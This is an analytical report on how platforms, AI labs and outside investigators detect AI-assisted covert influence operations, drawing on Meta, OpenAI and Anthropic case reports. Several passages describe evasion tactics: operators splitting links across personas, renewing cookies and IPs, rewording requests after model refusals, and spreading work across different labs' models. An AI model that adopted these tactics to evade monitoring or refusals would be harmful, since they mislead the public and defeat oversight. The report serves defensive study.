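Fake accounts are cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a Facebook account cost about 9 euro cents on average in 2025, and an Instagram account less than 1 cent. At that price, the contractor in the port city could buy forty Facebook accounts for under €4. The researchers also bought accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Meta's services, TikTok and YouTube.

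Operators can also reduce the links between active accounts. The Iranian network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa used clean devices and proxy servers, which disguise where a connection comes from. Meta still found it, presumably through other signals.

A more careful operator could give every persona its own links. In the earlier example, nearly a fifth of unrelated pairs share at least one link by chance, so a single shared link would be almost no evidence that two accounts are working together. The accounts could no longer make a page look popular by all promoting it, but they could still make the same argument in forty Groups without linking to anything.

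Some operators may already be moving in this direction. Cyabra, a company that analysed fake accounts for Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, found newer ones using AI-generated text to blend into existing conversations. The researchers warn that such accounts are less likely to be caught when operators split their work into small, scattered actions. Meta itself describes defenders' current advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite".

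### Reddit's automated filters

Reddit, where volunteers do much of the moderating, has added platform-wide detection. In a post on 6 July 2026, quoted by Social Media Today, it described a system that examines signals as soon as someone creates an account. The system then uses large language models to look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" among accounts that get through.

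Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that each day Reddit blocks 23 million views of spam, catches roughly 25,000 posts and comments, and cancels close to two million fake votes. Moderators could not have traced those votes themselves.

Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, though news reports give different baselines. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares the quarter with the same period a year earlier, while Engadget compares it with the previous three months. According to The Star, Reddit attributes the growth in the spam it catches mainly to better tools rather than more spam on the site.

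Moderators still remove far more than 25,000 posts and comments a day. Reddit counted over 81 million moderator removals in the second half of 2025, or about 440,000 a day. Automated tools such as AutoModerator handled 68.6% of them, leaving almost 140,000 a day for people. These totals give some idea of the work Reddit would have to take on if its volunteers stopped, but they don't show who is better at finding deception, because many of the removed posts were off-topic or badly formatted.

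In spring 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* describes the checks as targeted and rare. An account may trigger a check by how quickly it tries to write or post, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, and it labels the bots it permits. It also prohibits people from using scripts or AI agents to create accounts in bulk. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

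These rules target automation, which an influence operation may not need. The contractor's four employees could pass a check that only confirms a person is present. They could then paste in comments written by a chatbot, since Reddit allows people to write posts with AI unless a subreddit's moderators forbid it.

The trouble in r/biohackers gives a rough idea of what the filters can miss. The filters were already producing results in the first quarter of 2026, and The Star reports that stealth marketing aimed at chatbots is one of their targets. Yet the moderators' complaints reported by 404 Media date from May. Reddit may have caught most of the spam, but volunteers had to deal with the rest.

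Some of Reddit's other decisions make that work more difficult. For example, Reddit lets users hide their posting history, and PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that moderators had seen bot farms use this option.

### An outside test and the platforms' own disclosures

Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried to measure how much the platforms miss. They published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and paid commercial suppliers for fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. This gave them a list of 30,011 fake accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, they checked how many were still online.

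| Platform | Bought accounts removed | What the company discloses about influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | No enforcement updates during the period the test covered |
| YouTube | 55% | Channels removed, language, political slant and sometimes country |
| Facebook | 39% | Accounts removed, followers, tactics, apparent origin and, for some networks, ad spending |
| Instagram | 22% | Covered in the same Meta threat reports as Facebook |
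| TikTok | 4% | Accounts removed, followers and aim of each network |

The average across all seven platforms, including Bluesky and the Russian network VKontakte, was 50.4%, up from about 13% in 2024. Facebook also detected and suspended accounts that the researchers tried to create automatically, so its defences at sign-up were stronger than its removal rate suggests.

The bought accounts promoted harmless posts, and a platform might reasonably give political deception a higher priority. But accounts that sell likes in bulk should be easier to catch than a persona run patiently in a neighbourhood Group.

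TikTok removed fake activity from posts that the researchers reported directly, but similar activity remained on posts they hadn't reported. The company could evidently act once someone outside pointed out the problem. This is a good reason to keep a way for communities to send warnings, even if the platform has much better data.

TikTok is unusually open about the operations it finds. TechBriefly's *No more secrets* (2024) reports that the company began listing each network separately and disrupted 15 operations with 3,001 accounts in the first four months of 2024. By September 2025, TikTok (2025) was referring to monthly disclosures. It also announced that it had removed three covert networks around the Philippine midterm elections, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

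YouTube's disclosures cover more campaigns in less detail. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists dozens of campaigns, from a single channel linked to Iran to a batch of 5,090 linked to China, and describes each in a sentence or two. The entries for April and May omit how many people followed the channels and whether the operators used AI. The few outside leads that Google credits in those months came from Meta and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, and none came from a volunteer moderator.

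In the Riga test, a platform's transparency was a poor guide to how well it removed fake accounts. TikTok, which the researchers single out for its transparency, removed the smallest share. X published no enforcement updates, yet it removed more than any other platform except VKontakte. A moderator deciding which platform to trust with a warning could not have learned this from the companies' own reports.

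### What platforms have reason to find and publish

Advertising money from influence operations is probably too small to discourage enforcement. Meta gives spending figures for five of the nine networks it describes, totaling about $57,000. The desire for growth may discourage enforcement more, because extra checks at sign-up deter some genuine users, and fake accounts can make a service look busier.

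Companies also have commercial reasons to remove fake accounts. Advertisers don't want to pay to reach bots, and Social Media Today notes that Reddit is valuable to AI companies because its discussions reflect what real people think. But these reasons apply most strongly to spam and fake engagement. A platform loses very little money from a polite persona that buys no advertisements and attracts real replies.

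It is difficult to tell whether staff cuts have weakened detection. People still have to investigate suspected networks, so the number of investigators matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's move to more advanced AI systems for enforcement but gives no staffing figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new systems are helping investigators or replacing them.

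Most of the evidence for behavioural detection comes from companies that use it. Meta chooses which other threats to discuss in its reports, but it aims to cover all the influence networks it removes. This makes it harder to report only its best successes, though it still can't describe the networks it missed. Meta justifies its confidence in behavioural detection by noting that the networks it removed produced behavioural and technical signals. That argument is partly circular, because a network that hid those signals well enough would not be in the report.

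The reports also appear less often now. Meta published separate threat reports for the third and fourth quarters of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it announced that it would publish twice a year from 2026, partly to match the timing of reports required by EU law. The March 2026 report covered influence networks removed in the last three months of 2025. A Group administrator who relied on it could have waited five months to learn that one of those networks had been posting in the Group.

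Not every investigation started with Meta's own data. Meta found one Russian network after reviewing information from OpenAI. The network had invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with AI-generated analysts who spoke to camera. It had the smallest audience of the nine networks, with about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram.

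## The case for detection by AI labs

OpenAI found the people behind the Burke Institute because they were its own customers. They asked ChatGPT in Russian for mostly English posts promoting the institute's articles, and told it to hide any linguistic clue to where they came from. OpenAI could read those instructions, whereas Meta had only the accounts and the finished posts.

AI labs argue that operators have to explain some of their motive to a model to get usable text, even if they can hide it from readers. Anthropic adds that this explanation can come while an operator is still choosing targets, so a ban could stop an operation before anyone reads its content.

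The published cases leave little doubt that labs learn things no platform or moderator could know, but they are much weaker evidence that labs learn them in time.

### From a request to a public post

An investigation can start when an automated system flags suspicious use. A single request rarely proves misuse, because translating an article or building a website is ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places such requests in a "gray zone" and says the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging requests in isolation. By then, OpenAI had broken up more than 40 networks in twenty months, including networks of scammers, hackers and influence operators.

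In a Chinese network that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs", users often asked for a set number of short, chatty comments. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", which OpenAI says is a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated criticism. A novelist might want one comment in the voice of an angry American commuter, but would probably not need a batch of them with a character limit.

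Investigators then look for other accounts doing the same job, which is easier when operators automate their work. Anthropic found files of standing instructions that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The customer behind the 70 invented news sites always asked for the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.

Users in different countries can also turn out to be working from related instructions. OpenAI banned a geographically scattered group of users who were defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. One user, in Pakistan, wanted help following instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. Another, writing in Russian, asked ChatGPT to translate a separate set of instructions, apparently meant for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

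Some of the best evidence comes from the progress reports that operators write for their managers and ask a chatbot to polish. OpenAI learned from one such user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, of a programme that claimed 300 operators in a single province. According to one update, the programme had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments, which no platform could have worked out from its own data.

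Staff in influence operations also exaggerate to their bosses. Russian operatives whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). So investigators have to check the operatives' reports against what is online.

One way AI labs can find an operation's posts is to search for the text their models generated. In "Fish Food", a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The search can still work after light editing. One article by a cult leader's defenders matched ChatGPT's version almost exactly, except that somebody had removed the em-dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI. If another company's model wrote the posts, investigators can still search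 for a rare hashtag that the operator mentioned in a report.

But they can find only what a search can reach. If the contractor in the port city posts the widow's comments in a closed Facebook Group, the lab has the text but doesn't know it was posted there, and the group's moderator sees the comments without knowing their source.

### How early the labs were

Anthropic's Malaysian case is the best example of a lab seeing what others can't. An Istanbul technology company sold a system for manipulating elections, and its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the dashboards that ran roughly 1,000 fake X accounts. Anthropic could therefore see how the system made new accounts look established before using them and kept renewing their cookies and IP addresses. Platforms rely on traces like these to detect fake accounts, so Anthropic could see the operators designing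 a way around that detection.

The system also used census data and millions of voter records to target divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard attributed millions of views or likes on one senior official's account to the system, but that figure came from the seller's own software. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread into genuine communities and placed it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

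The network of 70 news sites also stayed in Category Two. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found that the operator rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Someone reading only one site would have seen an ordinary partisan outlet. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted the articles, mostly without any visible response.

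In this case, though, some of the evidence of coordination was already public. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and anyone following several of them could have noticed.

The dates in the labs' reports, and in news coverage of them, allow a rough check on how early the labs acted.

| Operation | An early public trace | Lab's report | Reach |
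|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's news sites | Near-identical articles, September 2025 | September 2026 | Category Two |
| Malaysian election system | News site registered, May 2026 | September 2026 | Category Two |
| "Fish Food" | Matching Telegram posts, August 2025 | February 2026 | Top of Category Three |
| Burke Institute | Website registered, February 2025 | August 2026 | Low Category Three |
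| Russian operation in Latin America | Fake email to schools in Peru, May 2026 | October 2026 | Category Five |
| Iranian fake journalists | First article, July 2025 | October 2026 | About a dozen news outlets |

Labs publish after they act, so the gaps in the table overstate the delays. Anthropic says it disrupted the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026. The French agency's sites had therefore been publishing for at least eleven weeks when Anthropic stepped in. The Malaysian ban came within four months of the news site's registration, while the operators were still adding to their system. Of the six cases, this one came closest to being caught during construction.

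If "early" means before an operation has a real audience, both of Anthropic's cases count as early but "Fish Food" does not. The most popular of its six tweets had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. According to OpenAI, the first came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and the second from an account with 827. An investigator who read the prompt the day it was written would have had little idea which tweet would spread.

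Anthropic has had mixed results in catching influence operations before elections. It caught a pro-government operator in Kenya who was preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election, well before the vote. It also found that Russian state media had used Claude to produce fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 vote. Going by the dates Anthropic gives for its disruptions, that ban came after the vote.

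### The widest-reaching case came to light late

The Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" had the greatest reach of any operation the company has disrupted, and it is also the clearest example of a late warning. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes how the operators ran a supposed research centre through an invented woman, Mia Clark, and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

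They used ChatGPT mostly to write to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR notes that a Peruvian news outlet had reported on one of these events. A Polish report about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who said they supported Bandera.

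That reaction put the operation in Category Five, the first at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Polish report dates from 2 July, three months before OpenAI published. OpenAI may have acted before it published, but a progress report describes something that has already happened. The paperwork that gives labs a good view of an operation's staff and methods is therefore a poor source of early warning.

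Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". If they had not used AI, OpenAI might never have heard of Mia Clark.

The Iranian operation in the same report depended much more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 pieces with small and midsize publications. One of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read.

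The operators used ChatGPT before each pitch, so this was the kind of operation a lab ought to catch early. Yet the articles appeared from July 2025 until October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. Individual pages don't need to look suspicious, because the deception is in the byline and it is not unusual for an Iranian to ask for help with an opinion piece about war with the United States.

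Editors also missed the operation. One of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site where anyone can sign up and the rules forbid pretending to be someone else. NPR found the posts still online after OpenAI's announcement.

### The refused plan against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The six-part draft plan included posting hostile comments, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. As in the situation the labs' argument describes, the operator explained the campaign to the model before it began.

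The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report, and OpenAI recognised five of the six parts in it. The report included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont", which led OpenAI to memes on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The artist's Pixiv page labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, so other AI models may have made some of the memes.

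The user's account was still working about two weeks after the refusal. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had yet read the exchange, since a model can refuse a request without any investigator noticing. Or investigators may have left the account open to learn more. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear which explanation is right. The difference matters because only a person who has read the request can warn a platform about it.

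The campaign failed anyway. The most-viewed version of its YouTube video had four views in late November, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. If that is true, the platforms stopped most of the campaign without needing to know about the October plan.

Users often reword their requests after a refusal. Anthropic reports that the sellers of the Malaysian system asked for a dossier that Claude identified as political defamation, then negotiated cleaner language so they could keep building towards the same result. Hackers similarly ask for innocent-looking pieces of code that they can assemble elsewhere.

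If a lab refuses the request and bans the user at once, it stops helping the operation but may learn nothing more about it. Keeping the account open lets the lab learn about the operation's targets and accounts, but the model may go on helping the operator.

### Work that happens somewhere else

Open-weight models are the most obvious gap in what the labs can see. The Chinese user's reports described teams that had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models, on their own equipment. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but nothing about the Takaichi campaign required a more advanced model, since short, angry comments are among the easiest things for any language model to write.

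Some operators accept the risk of detection and use monitored models even when they have alternatives. The two Chinese networks that OpenAI described in June 2026 attacked American technology policy with text from an American chatbot. They had to use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI says it doesn't know why they did this, but convenience or better English may explain it. A lab has no way to count the operators who avoid its models because they might be detected.

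A ban can also send an operator to another company. Anthropic's first published case, from 2025, was a commercial network that used Claude to direct more than 100 personas. The operator had instructed the personas to respond with humour when someone accused them of being bots. OpenAI later reported that the same actor was behind "A2Z", an operation it had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

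Other operations use models from more than one lab. In February 2025, OpenAI described Chinese users who had used, or tried to use, both its models and those of another American lab. A Russian operation, "Stop News", used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it seemed to be making with another company's model. When the work is split this way, the lab whose model writes the prompts doesn't see the videos, and the other lab may see only harmless descriptions of scenes.

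The Burke Institute was assembled from even more sources. ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts, so the AI-generated analysts in the institute's videos presumably came from another model. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong authors. The site attributed one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

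Other articles seem to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One called Germany's three-party "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light. Any German reader would have noticed the odd word, so a moderator of a German politics forum was as well placed to catch it as OpenAI, even without access to ChatGPT's logs.

People did much of the remaining work. In Latin America, the Russian operators hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and Antoniuk reports that much of the research centre's published material was the researchers' own. Another Russian operation had an FM radio station in the Central African Republic. A lab can withdraw its model from such an operation, but the staff and the audience remain. "Fish Food" is similar, because Rybar's main Telegram channel would still have about 1.4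 million subscribers if Rybar lost access to ChatGPT.

A small use of AI can expose a much larger operation. OpenAI investigated a few promotional posts and found a fake institute, a dozen Telegram channels and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. A lab's ability to detect an operation therefore depends less on how much of the operation runs on AI than on whether anyone involved uses a chatbot the lab monitors.

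### The privacy of everyone else

Platforms can link accounts by device and timing without reading private messages, but a lab's best evidence is what people type to its chatbot in private. The lab can't know in advance whose requests to check.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a model and 1,000 of them work on influence operations. If a filter caught 90% of the operators and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would flag 900 operators and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be an operator, and a person or another AI system would have to examine every flagged user more closely.

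The innocent users would include campaign volunteers, advertising copywriters and students of propaganda, and might include moderators. A moderator who pastes forty suspicious comments into a chatbot and asks whether one person wrote them will look similar, to the lab, to the person who wrote them.

Looking for clusters of accounts reduces these mistakes, since a student rarely has a dozen colleagues making the same requests from the same template. But labs still need to read the text. The Takaichi plan, for example, came from one account, and its purpose was clear only from the text.

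Investigators who review an account may see much more than the suspicious requests. OpenAI learned that some users worked in Cambodian scam centres from their requests to ChatGPT for tax advice, in which they gave their occupation as "scammer". The same kind of review could expose an innocent user's questions about a divorce or an illness.

Anthropic and OpenAI also share findings with authorities, which makes sense when a foreign state is impersonating voters. But the signs of a covert operation, such as a false name, a VPN and a request to disguise one's writing style, are also sensible precautions for a dissident. Threat reports cover the accounts that a lab believes it was right to ban, so they don't show how many other people it investigated.

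This drawback is easier to justify if the result is a warning that nobody else could have given than if a platform would have removed the operation within days.

### Whose interests the reports serve

Labs decide which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical. Investigators can learn from these cases what to look for, but readers can't use them to estimate how common influence operations are or what share of them Anthropic catches.

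OpenAI's June 2026 report covers the Chinese network that complained about data centres, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, so it has a direct interest in how the argument over them turns out.

The report's language reflects this interest. OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". X accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" had also targeted the company with claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI says were entirely false.

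Others quickly took up the findings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that they echoed recent rhetoric from elsewhere in the technology industry. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected them to encourage Republicans and AI supporters who were already alleging foreign meddling. The policy group FDD used them this way in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), citing the report while arguing that some countries use deception to stop their rivals from building AI.

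Yet the campaign had almost no effect. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported this near the top, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". Bloomberg's headline, by contrast, said the accounts were fuelling the opposition, but OpenAI had found no evidence of this.

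OpenAI was open about the failure. It reported little or no engagement, found no meaningful breakout, and called the debate over data centres legitimate. It also had to tell the public that its own product had written the posts, which is not good publicity. X appears to have suspended the accounts attacking ChatGPT that it checked independently, which gives some outside support to OpenAI's judgement of those accounts.

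The finding can be accurate even if the decision to publicise it was self-interested. Publicising it also went against Ben Nimmo's general advice about small operations. OpenAI had already banned the users, which lowers the risk, but the news coverage probably brought the campaign to far more people than its posts did. Some residents who complain about a data centre will now probably be accused of working for China, leaving the moderator of their local Group to deal with the reports.

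Outsiders can check part of what labs publish, but not the prompts, which only the lab has. Anyone who looks in time can see the domains, hashtags and posts, and people whom an operation has misused can say so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers listed by the Burke Institute say the affiliation was false.

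Researchers could test the labs' detection much as the Riga centre tested the platforms. They could open accounts, ask for batches of harmless comments in the voices of invented residents, and record how long each account lasted. Labs would need to agree not to count the test as misuse, but they wouldn't have to reveal any real customer's chats.

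## The case for shared detection, and who gave the first signal in known cases

The moderator of the port city's Facebook Group can't trace the widow's comments to their source. But if the moderator sent a few of them to the AI lab, investigators there could search the lab's records for the same words and probably find the contractor.

Supporters of shared detection think that catching most operations depends on people passing leads to one another like this, and on journalists and researchers outside the companies.

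A calculation with invented numbers shows why weak signs are worth pooling. Suppose one in a thousand newcomers to the Group is a persona, and the moderator is ten times as likely to suspect a persona as a genuine newcomer. A newcomer the moderator suspects then has about a 1% chance of being a persona, which is too low to justify a ban. If the platform has a separate sign of the same strength for the same account, the chance rises to about 9%. A third such sign, from a lab, raises it to about 50%.

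This only works if the signs are independent. A real immigrant who corrects their grammar with ChatGPT and reads the news from home through a VPN could show all three signs for the same innocent reason.

### Who holds this view

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, NGOs and multilateral bodies. Its members would agree on standards of evidence and give vetted researchers a secure place to analyse data. They would combine technical signals with civil-society reports, investigative journalism and tips from whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border cases and publish verified findings that national regulators could use as evidence.

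That list of sources doesn't name volunteer moderators, though they could presumably report as part of civil society. The proposal comes closer to them in a separate idea, where platforms would offer labels for posts that probably come from a swarm and users' feedback on the labels would form a "distributed early-warning grid". Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could corrupt the grid by approving its own propaganda and reporting its opponents.

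*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* sets out a framework with layers for data, models, agents, platforms, civic institutions and regional coordination. One reason to include local institutions is that a shortage of African-language training data can weaken automated defences as well as attacks, which makes people who speak those languages more valuable as observers.

The companies partly agree with the case for shared detection. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes from its scam cases that no single defender "holds enough of the picture to act as effectively alone".

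### A lead from Meta

OpenAI began investigating the operation it calls "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, but doesn't say what the lead contained. On Facebook, the operation ran Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it from someone else. A few of the Pages listed managers in Russia and Ukraine.

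OpenAI saw only one ChatGPT account from the operation. The user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian, including detailed edits to draft articles. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, which readers could not have known from the article.

The account also led OpenAI beyond Facebook, to commentary on African news websites. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles, but found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research archive or the university's library. The author's photo matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg on a Russian networking site for lawyers.

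Meta banned the Pages and OpenAI banned the account. The Pages had achieved little, with about 3,000 followers on one and almost none on three others. The articles had achieved more, and because of them OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four. But neither company could remove an article from a newspaper's website. The lead helped OpenAI work out what the operation was, but it came too late to keep the articles out of the press.

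### A tip about a radio station

The Central African case began with a tip to Anthropic from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, investigators outside the technology industry who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Their published research had shown that in 2017 Wagner created and funded Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the Central African Republic.

Anthropic followed up the tip and found the account of a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, who was producing material for the station every day. The user gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The user also told it to avoid formatting that makes text look machine-written. The operators obtained airtime for the same material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian state media company's training programme for foreign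 journalists.

Anthropic could also see how the user managed the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored journalists' articles against political criteria and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and continued. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants to draw the security forces' attention to them, but Claude refused.

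Nobody could have learned this by listening to the radio. But without the tip, Anthropic might have had little reason to look, since most of the text read like an ordinary local journalist's. The outside investigators also independently confirmed who was involved.

Anthropic banned the account and rated the operation Category Four. The tip revealed Claude's role in an operation that was already broadcasting daily, so it wasn't an early warning either.

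A case in Kenya shows that a tip can arrive before an operation gains a real audience. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT, and Anthropic found a user asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The user had also applied the same template to shop advertisements, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no real audience and graded the operation Category One.

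In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI passed the lead to Meta, and the operation looked quite different to each company. Meta found fabricated research papers on real academic sites and about $6,400 of advertising, some of it paid for in Guatemalan quetzales. OpenAI found a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Anyone who read only Meta's figures would have thought the audience was a few hundred people.

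### Public lists of indicators

A private lead reaches one company, but Meta also publishes indicators for anyone to use on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These include websites, accounts and patterns of behaviour from influence operations described in its threat reports.

A subreddit moderator could copy the website names into an AutoModerator rule that holds any post linking to them. A researcher could search other platforms for the same names, and a lab could look for them in its customers' requests.

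OpenAI used this kind of record in the Takaichi case. It noted that the use of Blogspot and Pixiv resembled earlier activity by Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that Meta had documented on those sites in 2023. So a record can still be useful two years later, even if the operation has changed its accounts and target.

Anthropic published a technical identifier that connects the French agency's 70 news sites to one hosting account. Another company could use it to recognise new sites under different names, as long as the agency keeps the same set-up.

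But website names are easy to change. Some of the campaigns related to Doppelganger also send readers through an intermediate address, so a moderator who filters only the final address will miss the posted link. Other campaigns promote genuine journalism. One Russian network advertised real Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy, so blocking those links would have blocked ordinary news. A persona that only chats may leave moderators nothing to list except an account name.

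When a company publishes a list of indicators, the operators also learn what it has found. This is a reason to share some indicators privately first, though moderators then wait the longest to see them.

### First signals in sixteen operations

The table covers the 16 AI-enabled influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI described in four reports between February and September 2026. Several of the operations began in 2025. The grades come from the Breakout Scale, and the audience listed for each operation is the one the company had found when it published.

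| Operation | First signal | Who acted | Audience by then | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Anthropic | Daily FM broadcasts, local news outlets | 4 |
| "No Bell", Africa | Lead from Meta | OpenAI and Meta | About 3,000 followers on one Page, articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Not stated | OpenAI | A few hundred followers per Page, articles on news sites | Low 4 |
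| "Fish Food", Russian content farm | Not stated | OpenAI | Over 150,000 views for one tweet | Top of 3 |
| Burke Institute | OpenAI's own investigation | OpenAI and Meta | 10,000–20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | Videos on several channels, no wider audience found | 3 |
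| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | About 300 fake influencer accounts, real audience unclear | 3 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | The group's own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| French agency's news sites | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian election system | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | No spread to real communities found | 2 |
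| Kenyan political tweets | Tip from OpenAI | Anthropic | None found | 1 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", US | Not stated | OpenAI | Little or none | 1 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", US | Not stated | OpenAI | Little or none | 1 |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Not stated | OpenAI | 108 views for the top meme on Pixiv | Not given |
| Russian state media desks | Anthropic's own work | Anthropic | State broadcasts, about 2,000 views for one matched post | Not given |

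Meta's August 2026 report describes nine networks besides Doppelganger. The table already includes one of them, the Burke Institute, so the other eight bring the total to 24.

| Source of the first signal | Labs' 16 operations | Meta's 8 other networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Platform | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Independent investigators | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Volunteer moderator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
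| Not stated | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Labs lead the count of first signals, but they also wrote the reports on the 16 operations in the first column. The networks Meta reported likewise raise the count for platforms. Since each company reports what it found itself, the totals can't show whether labs or platforms notice more operations.

The count of zero for moderators is more informative, though it isn't proof. All three companies sometimes credit outsiders by name. Anthropic thanks its rival OpenAI as well as INPACT, and Meta credits the think tank GLOBSEC for exposing the fake polling institute in Moldova. If moderators often supplied the tip that opened a case, at least one moderator would probably have appeared in these reports.

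An earlier case comes a little closer to detection by a community. In June 2025, OpenAI described "Sneer Review", an operation probably run from China that used ChatGPT to write comments and replies to them. One of its Reddit posts earned 44 upvotes, but two others either never appeared in their subreddits or didn't stay up. A screenshot attributes at least one removal to Reddit's filters, and OpenAI doesn't mention a moderator raising the alarm.

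The count gives some support for shared detection. Another organisation provided the first signal in three of the 11 lab-reported operations where that signal is known. Two of those three had reached Category Four, while none of the graded operations that labs found themselves had passed Category Three.

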